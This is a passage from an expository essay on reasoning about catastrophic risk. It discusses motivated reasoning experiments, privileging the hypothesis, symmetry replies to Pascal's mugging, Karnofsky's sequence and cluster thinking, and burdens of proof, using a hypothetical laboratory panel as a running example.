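One test is to ask what the objector would believe if someone fully answered her objection. The panel could ask its critic, "If the conversion turned out to release energy after all, would you accept our estimate for the third step?" If she says no, she isn't relying on the energy calculation, and the panel would do better to find out what she is relying on. It should still check the calculation, because an objection can be correct even if the objector doesn't much care about it.

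If an objector says that a good answer to her objection wouldn't change her mind, that isn't proof of bad faith. She might have several objections, each enough to keep her doubtful. In that case a good answer to one should still reduce her doubt a little, and it is fair to ask how much. Or her real reason may be a respectable one that she finds hard to put into words. Yudkowsky's list of the sources of stubborn disagreements includes patterns learned from experience and attitudes picked up from a profession, as well as self-deception and fear of having made a mistake. An engineer who has seen many confident forecasts fail may feel that a new one is wrong long before she can say which step she doubts. Her feeling is evidence to the extent that similar feelings of hers have been right before.

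Yudkowsky recommends asking openly about intuitions and professional habits, but leaving the objector to consider the more embarrassing possible motives privately. In his experience, conversations degenerate quickly when people psychoanalyse each other in public.

Defenders of risk arguments can fail this test as well. Someone who says she is worried because AI systems can't be taught what people want should become less worried if the systems turn out to understand it well. If she is just as worried as before but gives a different reason, the first reason probably contributed little to her worry. Her second reason may be good, but she should be able to say how probable she thought it was before she lost the first.

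### Writing the conclusion first

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes that B has an 85 percent chance of holding the diamond.

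The inquirer would have reached a different probability if the signs had been different, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion, so that conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. The signs the arguer cites can still be evidence about the boxes. If box B really has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one, the stamp is evidence that box B holds the diamond even when a paid arguer points it out. Yudkowsky warns readers against using the story to dismiss opponents, and notes that the world's cleverest arguer may truthfully say that the sun is shining.

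The story of how someone reached a view is more useful for checking one's own reasoning, because most people know roughly when they reached a conclusion and what they had read by then. A researcher who decided at nineteen that AI was dangerous, and has since read two hundred papers on the subject, may base her view on those papers or may still be relying on whatever first persuaded her. One way to tell is to ask whether any of the papers changed her estimate in a direction she didn't like. A sceptic who made up his mind after one bad newspaper article can ask the same about what he has read since.

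### Stopping the search at the right moment

In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Yudkowsky describes a subtler bias in how long people keep looking. They have a reason to stop when they like the answer they have reached, and a reason to call for more research when they dislike it. He builds on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe what they want, but whether it *compels* them to believe what they don't want.

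His warning signs depend on how hard it would be to get more evidence. We should suspect motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion and ignores evidence they could get quickly and easily. The critic of the third step calculated the energy only for small grains of the material. If the calculation for large lumps would take another afternoon, and she has had a month, the panel may wonder why she stopped. If it would take three years and a supercomputer, stopping was reasonable, and she only needs to say that large lumps remain unchecked.

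We should suspect motivated continuation when the evidence has started to favor a conclusion someone dislikes and they insist on waiting for expensive evidence that won't arrive soon. Yudkowsky's example is R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who denied that anyone had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He smoked, and tobacco firms employed him as a consultant.

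Fisher's hypothesis was legitimate, and his fees didn't refute it. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues gave a much better answer in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so for a gene to explain the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found a gene like that. Cornfield's argument would have been just as necessary, and worked just as well, if Fisher had never taken any money.

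Calls for more evidence can serve either side in disputes about catastrophe. A laboratory that dislikes the panel's report can ask for another two-year study and run the experiment in the meantime, while a campaigner who dislikes a reassuring report can ask for another safety review each time one finds nothing. It helps to ask both in advance what result would be enough, since someone who can't name one probably has another reason for wanting more study.

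### Motives on both sides

Dismissing a risk is usually more comfortable and more profitable than accepting it. A company that sells AI systems stands to lose money if regulators accept that the systems are dangerous, and its engineers would rather not believe that their work could kill people. Most people with no connection to AI also prefer to think their children will be fine.

The desire for importance, status and funding favours alarm. Working on the survival of humanity is more flattering than working on a minor software problem. A researcher whose friends all worry about AI may lose their respect if she stops worrying, and one whose salary comes from a fund for reducing existential risk would have to find other work. Carlsmith's suspicion that his own views reflect those of the worried people he talks to is about this sort of pressure, though selection could produce the same effect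 without these motives.

Some people have both a motive to warn of a danger and a motive to play it down. Critics who make the Distraction Argument say that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Other critics say that the same companies play down the danger to avoid regulation. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company in different years. But if the desire for profit would explain an executive's warning and her reassurance equally well, pointing it out can't help us decide whether what she said is true.

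The figures for the laboratory's advocate also apply to a committed defender of a risk argument. If he would defend the argument 90 percent of the time whether it was flawed or sound, his defence has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who applies this reasoning only to companies, or only to campaigners, uses the kind of unequal standard that Alexander described.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

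Psychologists have tested whether people judge evidence differently when they like its conclusion. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment, which used 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states with different laws. One study seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the results for half of the students, so that the quality of the methods could not explain any preference a side showed for one result.

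Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing. On a scale from −8 to +8, supporters gave an average of 1.4 to the study that favoured deterrence and −1.8 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1 respectively. After reading both studies, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they opposed it more. This is *attitude polarisation*, in which people who see the same mixed evidence move further apart.

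In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) used a medical threat instead of politics. They told students that a strip of paper would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency linked to later pancreatic disease. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Students in the second group waited about half a minute longer before accepting that the test was finished. About half of them retested themselves in some way, such as by dipping the strip again, compared with fewer than a fifth of the first group.

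Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students. Although they were asked to be even-handed, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer on opposing arguments and thought of more criticisms of them. When they chose what to read from a list that showed only each argument's source, they tended to choose sources on their own side. Those who knew most about politics showed some of the strongest effects, which suggests that knowledge can make people better at finding fault with what they dislike.

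In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found much the same process in two further experiments. People looked longer at arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

The finding that people rate agreeable evidence more highly has held up well, but the evidence for polarisation is weaker. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. Polarisation appeared when they asked people how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed, but not when they compared attitudes measured before and after. The students in 1979 had also reported their own change, so they may have been describing how they felt about the studies more than any real shift. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper,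 concludes that people with moderate views do sometimes become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often. It distinguishes this from forming an opinion for the first time.

Another weakness of the 1979 experiment was that every student read both studies, so no group read only one or neither. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and randomly assigned people to different information. When people on opposite sides of an issue saw the same evidence, they generally moved in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagreed afterwards, but no more than before.

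### Honest readers with different priors

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual designs of these experiments can't establish that people believe what they want to believe. Political loyalties are correlated with many prior beliefs, so when a supporter of capital punishment trusts one study more than another, the cause could be her wish to be right about capital punishment or her existing beliefs about murder and deterrence.

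A small calculation shows how an honest reader could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all studies on some chemical are good and find the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half are bad and no better than a coin toss. Two readers, who have no stake in the answer, see a study which finds that the chemical is safe. The first reader already gave safety a credence of 0.9, so she expected a good study to find it safe with probability

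0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A bad study would find safety with probability 0.5. By Bayes's theorem, the first reader now thinks there is a 0.82/(0.82 + 0.5) chance, or about 62 percent, that the study is good. The second reader gave safety a credence of 0.1. For him, a good study would find safety with probability 0.18, so he now thinks there is only a 26 percent chance that this one is good.

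They disagree sharply about the study's quality, and neither has done anything wrong. We reason the same way when a kitchen thermometer reads 300 degrees in a glass of tap water and we conclude that it is broken.

Both readers should still become more confident that the chemical is safe, the first going from 90 to about 95 percent and the second from 10 to about 21 percent. If a separate study of the same kind then finds the chemical dangerous, each should return to their starting estimate. Differing priors can easily explain why the students in 1979 rated the two studies differently, but they don't explain, at least in this simple model, why the students would end up further apart, which is the result later researchers had most trouble finding.

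The saliva test may have a similar explanation. Most students have good reason to think they are healthy. Those who believed that a healthy person's strip would change colour therefore had good reason to expect a change and to wait a little longer for it. The others expected no change, saw none, and put the strip away.

To separate motive from priors, a researcher needs evidence that an honest reader would treat the same way whatever she believed beforehand. Michael Thaler constructed such evidence in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked nearly 1,000 Americans factual questions with political overtones, such as how crime had changed under a particular president. Each participant gave the number that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then got a message that the answer was above her number or a message that it was below. The message came either from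 a source that was always accurate or from one that never was, and she had to judge which.

A truthful source says "above" when the answer is above her number, and a source that always lies says it when the answer is below. She gives each case a probability of 0.5, so both sources are equally likely to say "above", and the likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of "below". Whatever her politics, neither message should change how much she trusts the source.

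Thaler's participants rated the source as about nine percentage points more likely to be truthful when the message suited their political party. Prior beliefs about the answer can't explain the gap as long as participants really gave a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, so this is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the earlier experiments provide. The effect is fairly modest, though. A reader who learns that an objector has a motive should expect her to lean somewhat towards the answer she prefers, not to believe whatever suits her.

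### When closer scrutiny is reasonable

Even readers who look much harder at unwelcome evidence may have a defence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that scientists routinely spend more time on results that conflict with an established theory than on results that fit it. This seems sensible, because a conflicting result means that either the theory or the experiment is flawed, and it is useful to know which.

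Someone who spends an hour on an unwelcome study may find a real flaw in it or another explanation for its result, and that finding becomes part of her evidence. Someone on the other side who spends the hour on a different study may find different flaws. On Kelly's account, the two then have different evidence, and each may be responding reasonably to what she has. Kelly doesn't defend dismissing a study merely because it conflicts with one's view.

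He adds that the defence gets weaker once a person knows how she has divided her attention. Suppose a reader has ten studies that support her view and ten that oppose it, and half of each group are seriously flawed. She checks the unwelcome studies closely and finds four of the five flawed ones. She skims the welcome studies and finds only one of the five. After she discards the flawed studies she found, nine remain for her view and six against it. Every flaw she found was real, but the remaining studies seem to favour her view only because she checked the opposing ones more closely.

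If she remembers how carefully she checked each study, she can correct for the difference. Four of the nine welcome studies are still flawed, compared with one of the six unwelcome ones, so there are five good studies on each side. She should therefore give more weight to an unwelcome study that passed a careful check than to a welcome one that passed a quick check.

In a dispute about catastrophic risk, critics usually look for flaws in the risk argument and defenders look for flaws in the criticisms. A reader can use both sets of findings as long as she doesn't count a claim as confirmed when nobody has tried to refute it. Kelly's argument also gives her a reason not to accept "you only looked for problems because you dislike the conclusion" as a rebuttal, since the question is whether the problems exist.

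### Does it help to know which side someone is on?

People often guess at motives from group membership, and might assume that conservatives, progressives or people in the technology industry are too rigid to respond to evidence. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for political ideology in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so that nobody can choose a method that favours one side. Some members of this team had argued that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, others that both are equally rigid, and others that people at the extremes are the most rigid.

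The researchers began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity from earlier research and agreed unanimously on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. One pair was the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors.

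The two main studies included 6,181 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement from 0 to 100, read evidence for it that the researchers attributed to a university, and rated it again. Depending on the topic and the study, 54 to 68 percent of them raised their rating and 11 to 25 percent lowered it. In the first study, liberals' ratings changed by an average of about 20 points and conservatives' by about 18. In the second, the averages were 15 and 13.

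People with more extreme views also moved slightly less. When Bowes and colleagues combined the studies, each standard deviation increase in self-rated conservatism went with about one point less movement, and each standard deviation increase in extremism went with 1.0 to 1.5 points less. The team agreed on these numbers but accepted that readers could interpret them differently. Readers could see support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, because the difference was in that direction in both studies, or for the view that there is no difference, because it was so small.

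About a quarter of the variation in how far people moved came from stable differences between participants, but their politics accounted for very little of it. A critic's political label is therefore a poor guide to whether she responds to evidence, and how she reacted the last time somebody corrected her is likely to be a better one.

The experiment has limits as evidence about motives. It had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, so some of the change in ratings may have come from chance or from a wish to please the researchers. Unlike Thaler's design, it couldn't separate what people wanted from what they already believed. And the participants had nothing at stake beyond their politics, so the results don't show how much a salary or a public reputation would make someone slower to change their mind.

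## Giving one line of thought too much weight

An honest reader with nothing at stake can still misjudge a risk by thinking about only one possibility. Suppose the police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Snodgrass, for no reason except that Snodgrass could have done it. Yudkowsky, who invented this example, calls this mistake *privileging the hypothesis*, which means giving one possibility serious attention before any evidence singles it out.

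### How much evidence a name needs

One *bit* of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds on a claim. If everyone in the town is equally likely to be the murderer, the odds on Snodgrass start at 1 to 999,999. Doubling them 20 times multiplies them by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even. So it takes about 20 bits of evidence to reach a credence of one half in a single suspect.

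Most of the evidence needed to identify a culprit goes into producing a short list of suspects. Narrowing a million suspects to ten takes about 17 bits of evidence, and getting from ten to even odds on one of them takes about 3 more. A detective who names a suspect without evidence is acting as if someone had already gathered the first 17 bits.

Skipping that work makes later evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the detective and two colleagues each name a personal enemy, and only Snodgrass has brown hair. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. If a third of the town has brown hair, the report raises the probability that Snodgrass did it from one in a million to three in a million. But to police who consider only the three names, the report seems to identify Snodgrass as the killer.

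Even a fairly accurate test wouldn't justify the police in focusing on Snodgrass. Suppose a test always identifies the killer but also matches one innocent person in a thousand. About 1,000 innocent people in the town would match, so if the police test Snodgrass without other evidence against him and he matches, the chance that he is guilty is still only about 1 in 1,000.

The detective's reason doesn't have to be good enough for a court. A tip from an informant could justify looking at Snodgrass, and so could the detective's own record, if the people he names on a hunch usually turn out to be guilty. But he needs to have the reason when he proposes the name, rather than hope that the investigation will supply one.

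### Vivid catastrophes

A catastrophe can get attention in the same way. Nobody can list everything that might happen when a laboratory makes a new material, and most of the possibilities are dull. If someone describes one of them, such as grey dust spreading through a city, listeners may feel after an hour's discussion that there are only two possible outcomes, dust or no dust. In a satirical television report on the Large Hadron Collider, an opponent of the machine argued that it would either destroy the Earth or not, so the chance was about 50 percent. The interviewer later applied the same reasoning when he asked whether the two men should try to repopulate the planet if everyone else died, since they would either produce a baby or not.

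A detailed scenario needs evidence for each of its details. Evidence that the material could escape from the laboratory is not evidence that it could convert ordinary matter once outside, so the panel gave each step its own credence. Stories about AI need the same treatment. A story in which an AI system designs a virus and releases it in three airports can't be more probable than the general claim that people will lose control of AI in some way, because it is only one way for that claim to come true. This holds even though the virus story is easier to picture.

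When people doubt a safety argument, they tend to treat that doubt as evidence for whichever catastrophe they have been discussing. Suppose physicists disagree about how grains of the new material hold together, but the material is harmless on all of their theories. Their disagreement then gives little support to the idea that it would consume a city. Creationists make this mistake when they treat a dispute among biologists about how evolution works as support for intelligent design. The mistake is also easy to make with the formula from Ord and colleagues, in which P(X|not-A) is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. That probability has to account for all the ways the argument could be wrong, including the many in which nothing terrible happens.

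People can also give reassuring stories too much weight. "Someone would just switch it off" describes one way an encounter with a dangerous AI system could end, and a person who has thought of no other ending may treat it as the likely one.

### One clever objection against many reasons

A reader who spends a week on an interesting new objection may forget the rest of what she knows. Suppose she started with a credence of 10 percent that an experiment was dangerous, then found five independent reasons to think so, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rose from 1:9 to 27:1, a credence of about 96 percent. A critic then shows that one of the five reasons is no evidence at all. The other four still give odds of 9:1, so her credence should fall to 90 percent. She may feel that the whole case has collapsed, probably because she has been reading about only one part of it.

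She can guard against this by writing down her other reasons before she studies the objection. She should also check whether they are independent. If all five relied on the same measurement and the critic has shown it was wrong, her credence should go back to 10 percent. Kent's criticism of the collider bounds had a much smaller effect, because the theoretical case for safety didn't depend on those bounds.

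One very strong piece of evidence against a conclusion can outweigh many reasons for it. If the critic finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1:1,000, the reader's odds fall from 27:1 to 27:1,000, and her credence falls to about 3 percent, even though all five of her reasons are still good. She has to compare the strength of the evidence on each side rather than the number of arguments.

### The symmetry test

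One way to check whether a scenario should affect a decision is to describe its opposite. If the claim is that an action might prevent a catastrophe, the opposite is a catastrophe that the same action might cause. If the claim is that the action might cause a catastrophe, the opposite is one that might follow from not taking it. One can then ask whether any evidence makes one scenario more likely than the other.

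Suppose acting would lead to a loss L with probability p, and not acting would lead to an equal loss with probability q. The difference between the expected losses is

(p − q) × L.

If p and q are equal, the difference is zero no matter how large L is. So an enormous L can't settle the decision until somebody gives a reason to think p and q differ.

The oldest use of the test is the *many-gods* reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, since even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. The reply is that other gods are possible too. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, mentions two possible gods who would each damn anyone who believed in the other, and a god who finds it amusing to send believers to hell and sinners to heaven. Someone who acts on the possibility of Pascal's God has to explain why she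 ignores these others. The test is easier to apply when the stakes are finite, because one percent of an infinite reward is still infinite and ordinary subtraction no longer works.

The stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue to show how the test applies. Pascal first tries to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives the mugger a chance of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000) of delivering x days of bliss, so that no promise is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same x days each, so the expected reward again grows without limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster, but he admits that he would choose it only to keep his wallet.

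A stranger then offers a better reply. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger's trick was to mention the remote rewards for paying and leave out the equally remote rewards for refusing.

The mugger protests that he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, whereas a man without them might well make the same offer. The likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, so the mugger's offer makes it less likely that he has the powers he claims.

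Ord and colleagues use the test to defend their method. If a safety argument can always contain a hidden flaw, nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. A critic might therefore complain that their reasoning forbids everything. They answer that nobody can describe a believable way for a falling pencil to cause such a disaster. Holding on to the pencil seems no less likely to cause one, so the expected losses from dropping it and holding it balance.

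The weakest part of all these replies is the claim that the probabilities are equal. Not knowing which of two probabilities is larger doesn't show that they are the same, and a vast reward magnifies any difference. With 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss at stake, a difference of one in 100 quadrillion is worth ten days, and Pascal's wallet was worth one day. Hiller and Hasan accept that one set of possibilities might in fact be more likely than the other, but they argue that Pascal has no reason to give either set a higher total expected value. They allow that he should perhaps pay if he had such a reason. This will satisfy people who think we should give equal credence to possibilities we can't tell apart, but not those who think that such ignorance leaves us with no definite probabilities to subtract.

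### When the opposite is less likely

Almost anyone can invent an opposite scenario, so inventing one proves very little. A seat belt could trap a driver in a burning car, but crash records show that belts save many more people than they trap.

Thorstad calls the exchange of invented scenarios the *naming game*. One of his targets is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which says that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will become very low, and stay low, if humanity survives the next few centuries. If it is true, preventing a catastrophe today could secure an enormous future. Thorstad offers a rival, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He thinks the sensible reply is that this scenario is wildly implausible, and that it would be pointless to invent a third one full of Christmas cheer. He would give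 the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He demands that people who rely on the time of perils hypothesis also argue about how plausible that hypothesis is.

He adds that most specific claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they can't be true together. At most 100 mutually exclusive scenarios can have a probability of 1 percent each, and people could describe millions. A scenario therefore needs support before it gets 1 percent, though this argument doesn't show which scenarios have that support.

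The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's post that he had already allowed for opposite scenarios that would cancel the high stakes. He doesn't count the time of carols among them because he finds it far less credible than the time of perils. There is good reason to agree with this comparison. People generally don't want to die in a disaster, so a civilisation that learned how to reduce its risks would probably try to do so, while nobody has a similar motive for compulsory carols. But this motive is much weaker support for the strong versions of the time of perils that Thorstad criticises, in which the risk per century falls by a factor of 10,000 or more and then stays low for a million years.

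A known mechanism can break the symmetry even when the probabilities are tiny. Hiller and Hasan have the mugger admit that Pascal could reasonably expect to be knocked out and robbed of his wallet. The mugger then points out that the chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, and suggests that Pascal ignore each of these chances in turn. But stepping back makes a blow less likely at every one of those moments without making any matching set of blows more likely, so Pascal steps back. Hiller and Hasan treat car emissions the same way. One drive has a slight chance of making the world better and a larger, though still slight, chance of making it worse, which is a reason to avoid frivolous drives.

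Two claims about the panel's laboratory show the difference. The first, from a campaigner, is that hidden observers from another world might destroy the Earth if the laboratory runs its experiment. The opposite claim is that they might destroy any world too timid to run it. Nobody has evidence for either, and even at a generous probability of one in a million each, they cancel. The second claim is that the experiment could make a material that escapes and converts ordinary matter. The opposite might be that such a material will one day appear elsewhere and people who never studied it will fail to stop it. That is a real possibility, but it requires the material to appear without the experiment. Suppose the panel gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with the 11 in 10,000 it originally gave to a catastrophe from the experiment.

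| Claim | Catastrophe if the experiment runs | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Extra expected deaths from running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden observers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| New material | 11 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8.72 million |

New evidence could change the first row. For example, if astronomers received a message warning us not to run the experiment, we would need separate estimates for the hidden observers too.

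Sometimes both scenarios have a plausible mechanism. A pause in AI development could prevent a catastrophe by giving researchers more time, or cause one by letting less careful developers take the lead. A critic who mentions the second possibility makes a fair point, but she can't conclude that it cancels the first without an estimate of both.

Balfour used the example of a mugger to argue that people who maximise expected value would have to devote even their smallest decisions to the long-term future. Hiller and Hasan say their reply defeats this argument only where the tiny risks to future people have equally likely opposites, and they think at least some of those risks do.

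### One chain of estimates or several perspectives

The symmetry test compares scenarios, but a person can also give too much weight to one method of reasoning. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, contrasts two ways of making a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks the decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In *cluster thinking*, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar decisions, and limits the weight of each according to its uncertainty.

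His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches how to improve the odds of colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for his doubts. He halves the vaccination estimate twice. He cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, to one 8,000th of its original value. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy when the benefit includes all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but gives it little weight because it is so shaky. She chooses the vaccines because the more reliable signs favour them.

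Under cluster thinking, a sufficiently uncertain argument can't decide the matter, however large its numbers are. Karnofsky says that a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty should count no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. He usually combines this with what he calls *regression to normality*, which means requiring more reliable support for arguments with stranger practical conclusions.

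The two methods can respond differently to the same objection. Suppose the laboratory's experiment would lead to a treatment that saves four million lives. With the panel's original estimate of 0.0011, the expected loss is 8.8 million lives, so a sequence thinker cancels the experiment. Then the critic of the third step publishes her objection, and the estimate falls to 0.00038. The expected loss is now about three million lives, so the sequence thinker allows the experiment.

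A cluster thinker might weigh four perspectives, with weights that are only illustrative:

| Perspective | Weight | Before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss calculation | 2 | Cancel | Go ahead |
| Opinion of outside physicists | 3 | Cancel | Cancel |
| Record of similar experiments | 3 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Rule against irreversible risks | 3 | Cancel | Cancel |

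The objection narrows the balance from 8 against 3 to 6 against 5, but she still cancels the experiment. She would do the same if the critic had claimed a reduction a thousand times larger. But if other people checked the critic's work and got the same answer, the calculation might deserve a weight of 4, and the experiment would go ahead by 7 to 6. Their agreement might also change the outside physicists' minds. Karnofsky gives similar advice to people who are told that their argument contains no mistake but deserves little weight. Making an estimate more reliable can help even if everyone already accepts the number, and so can finding a different kind of argument for the same conclusion.

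Now suppose someone reminds them both that a catastrophe would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives. The sequence thinker's expected loss rises to 3.8 trillion lives, and the four million patients no longer affect the answer. For the cluster thinker, the first row changes back to "cancel", but its weight stays at 2.

### What each method is good for

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better final decisions, mainly because one bad estimate in a long chain can make the result badly wrong. He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which depends on ten propositions. Hanson gives each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If all ten are at 70 percent, the chance of success is about 3 percent. If one of them is really 1 in 100,000, the chance is less than one in a million. A mistake like this does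 less harm to a cluster thinker's decision, because the calculation is only one of the things she considers.

He also argues that successful forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust the most extreme one. This evidence is useful, but it comes from subjects such as elections and finance, where forecasters regularly find out how they did, so it gives less guidance about events that have never happened. In another argument, he considers someone who knows her judgment is poor because she is drunk, and who has just thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. She shouldn't try to estimate how much less to trust that reason because of her drunkenness, since she would be estimating while drunk. She should refuse to do anything so unusual.

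Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating and examining ideas, and he suspects the world needs more of it. Other people can see where to object to a chain of explicit estimates, as the critic of the third step could with the panel's report. Sequence thinking can also lead to conclusions that custom and expert opinion would have discouraged. He therefore recommends using it to explore a question and using cluster thinking to make the final choice.

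### How cluster thinking can bury a good argument

Limiting the weight of strange arguments also limits the weight of the correct ones. Robert Wiblin, commenting on Karnofsky's post, imagines a cluster thinker who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system. She gives a space charity five out of five for importance but prefers another charity overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than she thought. The charity already has the top score, so her decision doesn't change. Wiblin suspects cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come in the cases that matter most.

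Karnofsky denied that ignoring the discovery would necessarily be a mistake. He also denied that his method sacrifices the average result for the typical one. Whether he is right depends on how reliable the link is between the size of the universe and the charity's work. A larger universe gives little reason to prefer the charity if nobody knows whether it makes space travel more likely. But if there is good evidence that it does, a method that can't respond to the discovery has a serious fault.

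Nick Beckstead raised a similar problem with a smaller-scale example. Several minor considerations, such as politeness and company policy, might favour an action, while a single uncertain one suggests that the action could cause a nuclear meltdown. In any sensible method, the possible meltdown has to outweigh the other considerations. Karnofsky answered that uncertainty limits how much weight an argument can get, but that importance still matters within that limit. High stakes can therefore give a moderately certain argument a lot of weight, but not an extremely uncertain one.

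This works for the meltdown case because engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail. It helps less with unprecedented catastrophes. Arguments about them start with no track record and often few expert supporters, and their conclusions sound strange, so a cluster thinker will mark them down from several perspectives at once. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction would have scored badly in 1933. Karnofsky himself says he at first gave too little weight to arguments about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because he didn't realise how much work had gone into them.

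Some of those low marks may also overlap. If the experts reject an argument mainly because it sounds strange, "experts reject it" and "it sounds strange" are partly the same consideration, and a cluster thinker who gives each its full weight counts the overlap twice. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued similarly in the comments that adding a slight variation of a model can shift the combined answer a lot while supplying hardly any new information. He also thought that when two confident models give radically different answers, one is probably badly wrong, and that people should look for the mistake before settling on a figure between them.

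Cluster thinking can also make it easy to ignore objections. Helen Toner observed that someone who loses one argument and produces another may be weighing many perspectives or may be rationalising. Karnofsky replied that he often can't tell which, and has mistaken each for the other. Beckstead worried that he might rationalise too, since a person with ten arguments can always say that nine remain. He suggested re-examining the others whenever one is badly weakened. The earlier reader with five reasons can keep her conclusion after losing one, as long as she lowers her credence from 96 to 90 percent.

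Karnofsky guards against dismissing a good idea by supporting work that tests it, even while he thinks it is probably wrong in its present form. A cluster thinker who isn't persuaded by a new risk argument can still fund a few months of research into its weakest step. If the research makes the argument more reliable, she has to give it more weight in her next decision.

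## Who has to prove what, and when a probability is too small to count

Research into the weakest step of a risk argument may still leave the question open, and people then tend to argue about who has to prove what. A laboratory might say nobody has shown its experiment is dangerous, while a campaigner says nobody has shown it is safe. Both statements can be true. The outcome then depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule for which side loses if neither makes its case.

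Courts, debates and practical decisions need different rules about the burden of proof. A rule that works well in court can mislead someone who only wants to know what to believe, and it can be dangerous to use a good debating rule to decide whether to run an experiment.

### The burden in court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) distinguishes the *burden of persuasion* from the *burden of production*. The burden of persuasion stays with one party for the whole trial, and that party loses if the court remains unconvinced. The burden of production is a duty to offer evidence on a particular issue, and it can pass back and forth. The law also sets how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil cases, one side only needs more convincing evidence than the other, while a criminal prosecutor has to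 prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The legal scholar Wigmore called the burden of persuasion the risk of nonpersuasion. In his example, A wants M to invest in some property and B wants him not to. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If neither A nor B says anything, M keeps his money and B wins. The laboratory's case works the same way. If the argument is inconclusive, the experiment is stopped when the laboratory needs a licence to run it and goes ahead when the campaigner needs a court order to stop it, though the material is equally dangerous in both cases.

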